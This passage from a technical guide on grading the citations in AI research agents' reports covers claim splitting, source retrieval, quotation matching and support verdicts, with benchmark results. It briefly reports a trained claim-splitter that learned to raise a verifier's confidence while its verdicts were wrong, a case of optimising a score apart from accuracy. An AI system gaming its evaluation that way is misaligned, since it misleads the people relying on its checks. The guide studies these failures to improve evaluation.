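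A claim can need more or less context than it seems to. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, the host of a podcast about electric vehicles has free-market views that clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a grader might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark it false, although the original sentence was true. By contrast, "the court" that stopped the Florida recount needs no further description, because it can only be the US Supreme Court.

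Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context would change the verdict. They take an extracted claim, *C*, and have a model write *C*max, a version that includes as much of the surrounding context as possible. They search for evidence for each version separately and check whether it supports that version. If only one version is supported, *C* omits context that affects the verdict. They also count it as a problem if both versions are supported but the evidence found for *C* does not support *C*max. This could happen if a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" found a page about a designer of buildings, when the original sentence called Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

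For the falls drug, *C* might be "the drug reduced falls by 12%", and *C*max would add the age group and the six months. The trial supports *C*max but not *C*, so the claim must keep those qualifiers. Adding the name of the hospital that ran the trial would probably not change the verdict, so the claim can omit it. The test misses any qualifier that the agent left out of the report entirely, because *C*max draws only on the report and the question.

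Metropolitansky and Larson compared the methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for each. These are their results for three of them, in per cent:

| Measure | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that follow from the text | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| Verifiable details captured | 87.6 | 56.1 | 87.4 |
| Unverifiable details not explicitly included | 88.8 | 96.9 | 26.2 |
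| Claims that pass the context test, with Google Search | 80.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 |

VeriScore's lists contain little unverifiable material, partly because they are short. They miss 44% of the verifiable details, so they would be a poor basis for a rule that every claim needs a source. SAFE captures far more of those details but also keeps most of the unverifiable material. Claimify does well at both capturing verifiable details and leaving out unverifiable material, although its designers chose the measures and ran the comparison on a single set of answers.

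The methods differ least on context. Even with Claimify, about a fifth of the claims fail the context test, and for 11.5% of claims, adding context reverses the verdict. At that rate, the verdicts on 11 or 12 claims in a 100-claim report would depend on how the grader phrased them.

### How finely to split

Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting a text into ever smaller claims has no clear end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but someone could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

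*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information it contains. One piece gives an atomicity of 0, two give 1 and four give 2, so a higher number means a coarser claim, despite the name. A claim that is partly trivial, such as "California exists", gets −1. The corrected sentence about the falls drug has an atomicity of 1 if each of its two findings counts as one piece.

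Lu and colleagues tested several verifiers (models that classify claims as true or false) on claims of different sizes. They measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false", which correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). With retrieved evidence, the general-purpose Llama3-8B was most confident on claims containing one piece of information (an atomicity of 0), while a smaller model trained for this kind of checking did best on claims containing four (an atomicity of 2). Splitting every claim into single facts would therefore have helped Llama3-8B but hindered the smaller model.

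They then trained a small program to decide, one claim at a time, whether to split further, using the change in the verifier's confidence as the reward. Compared with fixed methods of splitting, the program raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on claims with an atomicity of 1 or 2. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on claims taken from PerplexityAI's answers.

On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose, but Lu and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as negligible, and some of their detailed results are worse. For ChatGPT claims with an atomicity of 2, checked against retrieved evidence, the trained program produced the highest confidence but an accuracy of 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the four fixed methods. The program had learned to split claims in ways that raised the verifier's confidence even when its verdicts were wrong.

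Splitting a passage too finely can also lead a verifier to reject a true passage. In these tests, a passage counts as true only if the verifier accepts every part. If a verifier correctly accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept every part of a true passage about 66% of the time when there are eight parts, but only about 31% of the time when there are 23.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the two risks. They first trained their system, Distill-Align-Decompose, on example splits written by a much larger model. In further training, they rewarded it for correct formatting, for splits that lead the verifier to the right answer, and for passing a checklist. The checklist covers, among other things, whether each claim names what it refers to and includes any time, condition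 or scope it depends on.

Before splitting a sentence, the system also lists the relationships that the split must preserve, such as cause, comparison, negation and who said what. In the falls report, this step should catch the word "so", which connects the recommendation to its reasons. Most other splitters would produce separate claims with no record that one was supposed to follow from the others.

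Across six test settings, Distill-Align-Decompose averaged 8.14 claims per passage and scored 71.75 on macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported passages. FActScore's method produced 22.92 claims and scored 65.51, and the program from Lu and colleagues produced 1.66 and scored 65.91. These figures fit the idea that producing too many or too few claims lowers the score, but the systems also differed in their instructions and training, and some in their underlying models. VeriScore's method, run on the same model as Distill-Align-Decompose, produced almost as many claims (8.33) and scored 69.76, so about two points of the improvement came from something other than the number of claims.

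The harm from splitting too little was clearest on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The program from Lu and colleagues accepted 93.69% of the supported answers but caught only 8.02% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues explain that an unsupported answer usually mixes good claims with bad ones, and a search based on all of them together is unlikely to find the page that contradicts one detail. Distill-Align-Decompose caught 50% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 61.06% of the supported ones.

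For an evidence-linked criterion, it is sensible to stop splitting a claim when a further split would remove a detail that could change the verdict. "In adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months" gives an age group, a size and a time, and one passage in the trial can support all three. Splitting it into "the trial included adults over 65" and "the drug reduced falls" would produce two claims that pass easily and leave the claim that mattered unchecked. Even after a good split, the six-month and twelve-month findings can each pass while a summary based on only one of them misleads.

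### Finding the source of an uncited claim

A writer who spends a paragraph on one trial usually cites it once. If the grader checks only the sentences that contain a citation, the rest of the paragraph goes unexamined. If it fails every sentence without one, it punishes normal writing. *DEER* handles this by extracting all the statements in a report, including opinions and summaries, and sorting them by where their evidence should be. The model works on 20 sentences at a time but sees the whole report. Its six types are below, with invented examples from a longer report on the falls drug:

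| Type | Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | "In adults over 65 the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months", with a link to the trial |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section | "By twelve months the benefit had gone." |
| C | A citation in an earlier section | "The benefit at six months was limited to older patients." |
| D | None needed, because the sentence summarises or describes the report | "This report has reviewed the evidence on the drug." |
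| E | None needed, because the claim is common knowledge or the author's opinion | "A fall can cause a serious injury." |
| F | Needed but missing | "The drug is cheaper than physiotherapy." |

For types B and C, the model names the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. *DEER* calls this back-tracking and illustrates it with a report on solar cells. One sentence gives their efficiency and cites a source. The next attributes the improvement to layers of different materials and has no citation, so it inherits the first sentence's citation. A third sentence claims that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. No earlier citation covers this, so the claim is type F.

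An inherited citation is only a possible source for the claim, so the grader still has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. A wrong citation is therefore unlikely to make an unsupported claim pass, but it can make a well-supported claim fail if the real source is cited two sentences further back.

In the reports that *DEER* examined, only 62.5% of type A, B and C claims had a citation in the same sentence. A checker that looked only at cited sentences would miss the other 37.5%. *DEER* estimates that back-tracking extends the check to about 91%. This figure excludes type F claims, so it measures how well the method finds existing sources, not how many claims lack one.

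A simpler approach is to collect every citation within a few sentences of the claim. On 131 claims of types B and C that the model had already classified correctly, the widest window tested found 93% of the right citations, but only 56% of what it collected was relevant. Back-tracking found 74% of the right citations, and 71% of its choices were relevant, so it gives the grader less to read.

Sorting the claims is the weaker part of the process. The model *DEER* uses found 90.7% of the 728 claims that people had extracted from two reports, but its F1 score for assigning the six types was only 67.5. The score rises to 79 if the types are merged into two groups, A to C and D to F, but this puts unsourced factual claims in the same group as harmless summaries, which an evidence-linked criterion must distinguish.

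*DEER* measures claim factuality as the share of type A, B and C claims that their sources support, so type F claims do not affect that score. They lower only evidence coverage, the share of all statements in the report that are type A, B or C.

The corrected falls report has two findings that the trial supports, one price claim without a source and one recommendation, which would probably count as an opinion. If the model classifies the price claim as type F, factuality is 100% (two out of two) and coverage is 50% (two out of four). If the model instead treats the trial linked in the previous sentence as the price claim's source, the claim becomes type B. The grader then finds nothing about price in the trial and fails the claim, so factuality drops to 67% and coverage rises to 75% for the same report. The criterion for the falls drug avoids this problem because a price claim without a supporting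 source fails whichever type it is.

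## Checking that the source opens and contains the quotation

Once each claim has a citation, the grader can start with two checks that need little judgment. Software requests the cited page, then searches it for the quoted words. Either check can wrongly reject an accurate citation, because some websites block automated requests and text extracted from PDFs can be garbled, so the grader needs rules for those cases.

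### Opening the source

A program that requests a web page receives a numeric code. A code of 200 means the server sent a page, 404 means it found no such page, and 403 means it refused the request. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links produced by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were dead, depending on the system.

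A dead link can mean that the page has gone or that the agent made up the address. Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy from any date and hallucinated if it had none. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale. Google's agent did worse, and 13.3% of all its links were dead with no archived copy.

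A missing archive copy does not prove that the agent invented the page, because the archive lacks many real pages. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but this error raises them, since a real page that the archive missed counts as hallucinated. A grader should treat a missing copy as a reason to look further.

Pages that exist but will not open are a bigger problem for scoring. In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, servers refused 6.6% to 17.0% of requests, depending on the model. Most refusals came from academic publishers, and an audit with an automated browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live. A grader that treated every refusal as a dead link would penalise agents for citing journals.

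Rao and colleagues also built a link checker and gave it to three models to use on their own answers. Dead links fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 they fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. The researchers audited 600 of these and found that 89% were live or merely blocked.

Suppose a report has 40 citations, of which 30 pass, four fail and six lead to pages the grader can't open. The score is 75% if the six count as failures, 88% if the grader leaves them out, and 90% if they count as passes. Counting them as passes gives credit for citations that nobody has checked, and leaving them out lets an agent with weak evidence avoid a penalty by citing paywalled sources. The criterion for the falls drug counts them as failures, which is harsh if the agent read the pages and quoted them correctly. The best solution is to give the grader a copy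 of what the agent read.

A saved copy also helps when a page changes, because the address may still work a month later even though the quoted sentence has gone. If the software that runs the agent stores each page as it downloads it, the grader can search the same text that the agent had. The agent should not make the copy itself, because it could add the quotation. If no copy was saved, the next best option is an archived snapshot from about the same date.

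### Finding the quotation

The strictest rule is an exact match, which requires the quoted characters to appear in the source as one unbroken string. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, found that faithful quotations from scientific papers regularly failed this test because the software that extracted text from the PDFs had hyphenated words at line ends, put spaces inside words and changed the quotation marks. Most graders therefore allow some differences, but each allowance also lets some false quotations pass.

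The falls trial says: "In adults over 65 the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months; no effect was seen at twelve months." These invented examples show what four rules could accept:

| Rule | Faithful quotation | False quotation that could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months" | "2% at six months" |
| Match after normalising case and symbols | "The drug reduced falls by 12% at six months" | "5 mm" where another source has "5 mM" |
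| Match with an ellipsis | "In adults over 65 the drug reduced falls … at six months" | "the drug reduced falls … by 90% … at six months" |
| Approximate match | "the drug reduced falls by 12% at 6 months" | "the drug reduced falls by 72% at six months" |

The exact rule accepts "2% at six months" because "12% at six months" contains those characters. Requiring the match to start and end at whole words fixes this.

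Normalising means converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, checked quotations from medical guidelines this way. Their software converts the text to lower case, standardises dashes, quotation marks and spaces, and removes reference markers, bullets and table markup. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalising. For Claude Opus 5, 99.5% matched exactly. Normalising carries a small risk, because lower case makes a concentration (5 mM) look the same as a length (5 mm).

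Quotations with gaps are common in law. In *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a model answering questions about Canadian statutes often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. A plain search would have flagged these quotations as fabricated, so *GRACE* accepts a quotation if every fragment occurs word for word in the statute. The medical study also requires the fragments to appear in their original order, but it ignores any fragment shorter than ten characters as long as two longer ones remain. The false quotation in the third row would pass under that rule because "by 90%" has only six characters. Checking every fragment would catch it, though an ellipsis can still leave out words that change the meaning.

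Lawyers also use square brackets to mark a change, as in "[W]here Congress explicitly enumerates certain exceptions". *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up legal citations, has the checker leave the bracketed word out of the search. If any other visible part of the quotation is missing from the court's opinion, the whole sentence counts as hallucinated. Software can't determine whether the bracketed change is fair, so someone has to read it.

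Approximate matching is the riskiest of the four. *mimeo* (2026), a system that turns experts' published work into instructions for agents, tries an exact match first and then accepts any passage with a similarity of at least 0.82. Changing 12% to 72% in the falls quotation alters one word in nine, so 89% of the words still match. The system also accepts quotations of fewer than 20 characters without searching for them, so it would accept "falls fell by 90%", which has 17. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether research papers are original, sets its threshold at only 0.6, but if no quotation passes the check, it withdraws a finding that earlier work refutes a paper's claim to novelty.

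Imran and Solanky rejected an even looser method, which compares the meanings of two passages numerically, because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass. A sensible grader would try the strict rules first, record which rule each quotation passed, and send approximate matches to a person. It should always require numbers and words such as "not" to match exactly.

Even simple matching finds problems that other grading misses. Imran and Solanky tested eight models on 100 questions about scientific papers. A model grader gave all eight between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but only 70.0% to 84.5% of each model's citations had text that occurred in the paper. Some of the missing quotations may have been faithful but still failed to match after normalising. Matching is especially good at catching quotations written from memory. Xu and colleagues could trace 80.2% of their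 trained model's quotations when it was given the statute, but only 16.8% when it was not.

### Recomputing a figure from a dataset

A figure calculated from data may not be stated anywhere, so the grader has to repeat the calculation. Suppose the falls trial published its data, which recorded 200 falls among the 500 people without the drug and 176 among the 500 with it. The reduction is (200 − 176) ÷ 200, or 12%. To check this, the grader opens the dataset version the agent named, runs the agent's query, applies the formula and compares the result with the claim, allowing for rounding.

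The version matters because researchers correct their data. If they later found four more falls in the drug group, the total would rise to 180 and the reduction would drop to 10%. A grader who used the new file would fail a calculation that was right when the agent made it. If a database changes daily and keeps no old versions, the agent has to save the rows it used. If a calculation involves random sampling, the agent should record the software version and random seed, or the criterion should set an acceptable margin of difference in advance.

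Rerunning a query also repeats any mistake in it. If the agent counted the people who fell instead of the falls, the grader would get the same wrong number. Somebody still has to read the query and check whether it measures what the claim describes.

### Copying quotations instead of generating them

Language models misquote because they normally retype a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code. The models typically substituted a plausible wrong token partway through or continued past the end of the passage.

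The proposed remedy, CopyGen, starts when the end of the model's output matches part of the source. It proposes a stretch of source text to copy, then checks each token by taking the difference between the model's score for that token and its score for the best alternative. CopyGen applies a learned correction to this difference and keeps the text before the first token that fails. It raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms across three small open models, but it does not guarantee an exact quotation.

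A stricter method, which GopherCite also used, allows the model to produce only tokens that continue a passage in the document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares this with letting the model write freely, then replacing nearly correct quotations with the most similar passage in the cited document. Under the strict method every quotation is exact, but the software discards the answer if the model keeps breaking the required format.

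On one set of general questions, Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 for identifying the right passage when it was only instructed to quote exactly. It scored 55.1 with the strict method and 61.9 with repair. But repair lowered another model's score on biomedical questions from 28.8 to 20.9. Repair can also leave a claim that doesn't match its quotation. If a model misquotes 12% as 72% and writes its claim to match, the software corrects the quotation but leaves the claim at 72%.

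The most reliable approach is to have the model point to a passage and let ordinary software copy it. The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern as "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a commercial version for its Claude models. A developer supplies the documents, and the software divides them into sentences. Claude writes its answer with citations in a standard format, and the software converts each citation into the quoted text and its location, given as a page range for a PDF or a character range for plain text.

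An earlier version of the documentation stated that Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee covers only the documents as supplied, so if a PDF's text was garbled on extraction, the quotation will be too. Claude can't cite scanned PDFs that have no extractable text. The current documentation warns that when a developer asks for a list of values, the feature does not guarantee a citation for each one, so a grader still has to look for claims without sources.

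The feature quotes whole sentences, so it could not cut off the falls trial's sentence before the twelve-month result. A citation could still leave out a limit that appears in a separate sentence of the source.

### Working links and failed fact checks

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often a working link leads to a page that supports the claim. They gave 14 models web search and asked them for cited reports on research questions drawn from a set of 130. A parser using fixed rules and no language model then split each report into sentences and paired them with its links. It applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage.

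Each pair of a sentence and a source went through three checks, scored 1 or 0:

- **Link Works** passes if software can retrieve the page. Errors, timeouts, paywalls and blocked requests all score 0.
- **Relevant Content** passes if a model grader finds that the page covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact Check** passes if a model grader finds that the page supports the facts in the sentence or is consistent with them. It scores 0 if the page contradicts them or does not mention them, or if the grader is unsure.

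For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. The 11 leading commercial models scored above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% of their citations passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 had a link score of 100.0% and a relevance score of 93.7%, yet it passed only 47.7% of its fact checks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest fact-check score, at 76.8%. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

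Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. These are the shares of citations that passed the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

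The average fall from two calls to 150 was 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. A developer who monitored only those two scores would have seen almost no change. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources, which is plausible. The results do not include the number of citations behind each percentage, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

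The study has other limits. The relevance grader was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so it could miss a relevant passage further down. Onweller and colleagues compared 50 to 100 of the fact-check grader's judgments with their own, but they relied on a single model grader, which may be biased. The parser may also have caused some failures by giving an uncited sentence a link meant only for its neighbour, as can happen with *DEER*'s back-tracking. The number of questions is also unclear, because one model's success rate of 83.3% is impossible with 130 questions but would fit 25 out of 30.

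A low fact-check score therefore doesn't mean that the remaining claims were false. Many may have been true statements with the wrong page attached.

### What a match leaves open

A quotation can pass all the checks in this section that software can run and still not support its claim. The first row of the original falls table is an example.

In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) distinguished matching from support when they tested a small model on aircraft accident reports. Under two ways of prompting the model, 54% and 59% of its quotations appeared word for word in the reports. The researchers did not treat those matches as evidence that the model had understood the accidents. They also did not assume that the other quotations misrepresented the reports, because a quotation with one wrong word can still convey the right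 meaning.

Copying quotations more accurately does not ensure that they support the claims. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

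## Judging whether the quoted passage supports the claim

After software has found a quotation in its source, a grader has to read the quotation and decide whether it supports the claim. Graders usually record more than pass or fail, because an agent can reword a slightly exaggerated claim but has to find a new source for an unsupported one.

### Four verdicts

In *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of medical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues had their model grader choose one of four verdicts. A passage gives full support if it directly supports every point in the claim, and partial support if it supports at least one point but not all of them. It gives no support if it supports none, even if it is on the same topic or uses the same words about something else. It contradicts the claim if it states the opposite of any point.

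The table applies the four verdicts to claims that cite this sentence from the falls trial: "In adults over 65 the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months; no effect was seen at twelve months."

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months. | Full support | The sentence gives the age group, the size of the effect and the time. |
| The drug reduces falls by 12%. | Partial support | The claim drops the age group and the six months. |
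| In adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months, and it is cheaper than physiotherapy. | Partial support | The sentence does not mention price. |
| The drug is cheaper than physiotherapy. | No support | The sentence does not mention price. |
| In adults over 65, the drug reduced falls at six and twelve months. | Contradiction | The trial saw no effect at twelve months. |

The last claim is partly right, but Zhang and colleagues' instructions give contradiction priority over the other verdicts. They also require a grader that can't decide between two verdicts to choose the one that gives less credit.

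Other schemes use different labels, and sometimes give the same label a different meaning. In *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in manuscripts, "Not Supported" means that the source refutes the claim, and "Not Enough Information" means that the source doesn't settle the matter. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which describes an entry in a citation-checking competition, has no label for contradiction but separates claims that overstate the cited paper from claims that only share its topic. A rubric therefore has to define its labels, or two graders who interpret a passage the same way could label the claim differently.

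The criterion also has to specify how much credit partial support earns. A report with four fully supported claims and six partially supported ones scores 40% if only full support counts, 70% if partial support earns half a point, and 100% if any support earns a full point. Half a point is reasonable for research on how models cite, but in a graded report it would reward an agent for dropping the age group and the six months, which are the details a health service most needs.

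### How much the grader reads

Suppose the agent quotes only "the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months" from a sentence about adults over 65. If the claim specifies that age group, the quotation alone supports it only in part, but a grader who reads the whole sentence would find full support. If the claim doesn't mention age, the quotation alone supports it fully, but the whole sentence supports it only in part.

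A grader who reads only the quotation learns what a busy reader could confirm without opening the source, but has to read the surrounding text to learn whether the source supports the claim. The criterion for the falls drug requires both, because the quotation has to include any nearby limits and the grader has to read the passage in context. *CompareDR* also has its grader give two verdicts, one based only on the sources the report cited for the claim and one based on any evidence collected during the check. Comparing the two verdicts reveals when a claim is true but cites the wrong source.

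For scientific papers, graders often read only the abstract, which is free and short but leaves out most of the detail. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) sorted 1,642 claims about a slime mould by how well the cited paper's abstract supported them. The abstracts supported 707 of the claims in detail and only the core of another 585. They were insufficient for the remaining 350, about a fifth.

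Verdicts based only on abstracts can miss support that appears later in a paper. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a model grader to check 4,649 genuine citations by three research agents against the cited papers' titles and abstracts. The grader judged that about 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% were the wrong paper. Some of the papers in the 47% may fully support the claim in their later sections.

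A compromise that takes less work is to open the full paper only when the abstract does not settle the question. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 91 claims taken from sentences in scientific papers. GPT-5.4 reached a verdict from the abstract for 61 claims, and 57 of those verdicts were correct. For the other 30, software retrieved passages from the full paper, and GPT-4 judged the claim again. GPT-4 gave 20 verdicts of support or contradiction, 13 of them correct, and left ten claims undecided, which was the right answer for nine.

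Some of the seven may not have been real mistakes, because the dataset's labels are based only on abstracts and a model could have found support in the body of the paper. But extra text does not always help. When GPT-4 handled both steps, access to the full papers lowered its score slightly, from 82.2 to 81.3.

The method also depends on the first reader reporting when the abstract is not enough to judge a claim. In a separate test on abstracts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged claims to be supported in 34% of the cases where the abstract could not settle them. If that model had been the first reader, those claims would not have reached the second step.

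### Claims that need several sources

Some claims are fully supported only by several passages together. For example, the claim that six months of the falls drug costs less than physiotherapy might rely on one list for the drug's price (£20 a month) and another for the price of physiotherapy (£150). Neither list alone would establish the claim, so a grader who judged each source separately would wrongly fail it.

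*CompareDR* allows several sources to support a claim jointly, but its grader must not fill in missing premises. Suppose the agent cites the falls trial and a survey showing that one fall in twenty breaks a bone, then claims that the drug prevents broken bones. Even if both sources are accurate, the claim also depends on the premise that the falls the drug prevents are as likely to break a bone as other falls. If the drug mainly prevents minor stumbles, it might prevent hardly any fractures. The agent should cite evidence for that premise or label the claim as an inference.

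Agents often fail to cite all the sources a claim needs. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) tested methods for summarising several documents at once. For statements supported by two or more documents, its new method found 64% of the relevant sources, compared with 38% for an earlier method. A method that always cited the two most likely documents found 57% of the sources, but only 55% of its citations were correct, compared with 75% for the new method.

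The same problem can occur within one document. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly described a family relationship involving Alberic III. The model cited the sentence that named him but not the sentences that described the relationship, so the citation did not support the answer.

To measure the effect, they divided documents into passages of one to 32 sentences and had four models cite those passages. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. A model grader gave each statement 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well its cited passages together supported it. The final score combined this grade with the share of cited passages that were relevant. Scores were lowest for passages of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, Llama-70B scored 0.37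 with one-sentence passages and 0.67 with eight-sentence passages.

Part of the improvement could come from the scoring, since an eight-sentence passage counts as relevant if even one of its sentences is. Even so, a rubric that allows only one short quotation per claim will lead agents to give incomplete evidence. It is better to allow several quotations and have the grader read them together.

### Quotations from clinical guidelines

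*Verifiable by Construction* measures how often models do all this when given good sources. Zhang and colleagues used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines. A third asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

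Fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question. They had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. These conditions were close to a best case, because the questions were drawn from the guidelines and the models received the section each question was based on about 92% of the time.

Each claim then went through a series of filters. A model picked out the sentences that made clinical claims. Software checked whether each had a citation and whether a quotation matched the guideline. Finally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the question, the claim and the matching quotations, and chose one of the four verdicts. These are the shares of all claims that remained after each filter for six of the models, in per cent:

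| Model | Has a citation | Quotation matches | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
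| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support. Many claims from the weakest models never reached the support check, partly because of where the models put their citations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and each citation counted only for the nearest claim before it. If a citation could cover up to five claims, the share of the model's claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%.

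Almost all of Claude Opus 5's claims passed the checks before the final verdict. Of the 645 claims with a matching quotation, the quotations fully supported 244, partially supported 399, did not support two, and contradicted none. A rubric that gave half a point for partial support would score the model at about 67%, and one that accepted any support would score it at 98%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. An unsupported addition is a point that the quotation doesn't mention. Strength inflation makes a recommendation or finding sound firmer, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". Scope inflation extends a finding to a wider group. A causal upgrade presents an association as causal.

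Of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls, 347 were unsupported additions. In one, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation did not say when to start. The rest were 40 cases of strength inflation, nine of scope inflation and five causal upgrades. An agent can often fix an unsupported addition with another quotation, but it has to rewrite an inflated claim.

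Long claims contain more points to support. Quoted passages fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long claims than GPT-5.4, but length explains only a small part of the gap between their rates of full support. If Claude Opus 5's claims had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, its rate among claims with a matching quotation would rise from 37.8% to about 45%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.4.

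Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had been given. For each partly supported claim with an unsupported addition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections for passages that supported the whole claim, and software checked that the passages were genuine. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found such passages for 316 of 345 of these claims by Claude Opus 5, which raised the share of Claude's claims that were fully supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. A clinician reading only Claude's quotations could not have fully confirmed those 316 claims.

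These results depend on the grader, so two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the grader on 91.4% of the claims and the other on 88.6%, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.86 for all three pairs.

Whenever a person and the model disagreed, the model had given the lower rating. One researcher found full support for four of the 30 claims that the model had judged partly supported, and the other found it for five. If the model was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, the true rate of full support would be about 46%. The main run also produced the lowest rate of Claude Opus 5's three runs; the other two produced 43.4% and 43.2%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the large gap between matching and support remains.

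Part of the gap also came from the instructions, which asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a passage supporting every point in the claim. Full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, while quotations across all the models became 27% longer. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached citations to fewer claims. A rubric should therefore ask for quotations that cover the whole claim, although this will not be enough for every agent.

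### Nine kinds of citation error

The four types of shortfall describe claims that go beyond a quotation. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of errors with VeriCite, a dataset of 1,453 citations from scientific writing. Of these, 504 are correct, and the rest fall into nine categories. For each category, the table gives an invented example based on the falls trial, the number of citations in the dataset, and the range of F1 scores for eight models that reasoned before answering. A model gets a high F1 score only if it finds most errors of that kind and is usually right when it reports one.

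| Kind of error | Invented example | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | "reduced falls by 21%" | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | "increased falls at six months" | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Tortured phrase | "reduced gravity incidents by 12%" | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Entity error | "vitamin D reduced falls by 12%" | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Over-generalisation | "reduces falls by 12%" at any age | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
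| Over-specific | "reduced falls by 12% in women over 65" | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | "reduced falls and is cheaper than physiotherapy" | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| No evidence | "is cheaper than physiotherapy" | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Other | An error that fits none of these categories | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

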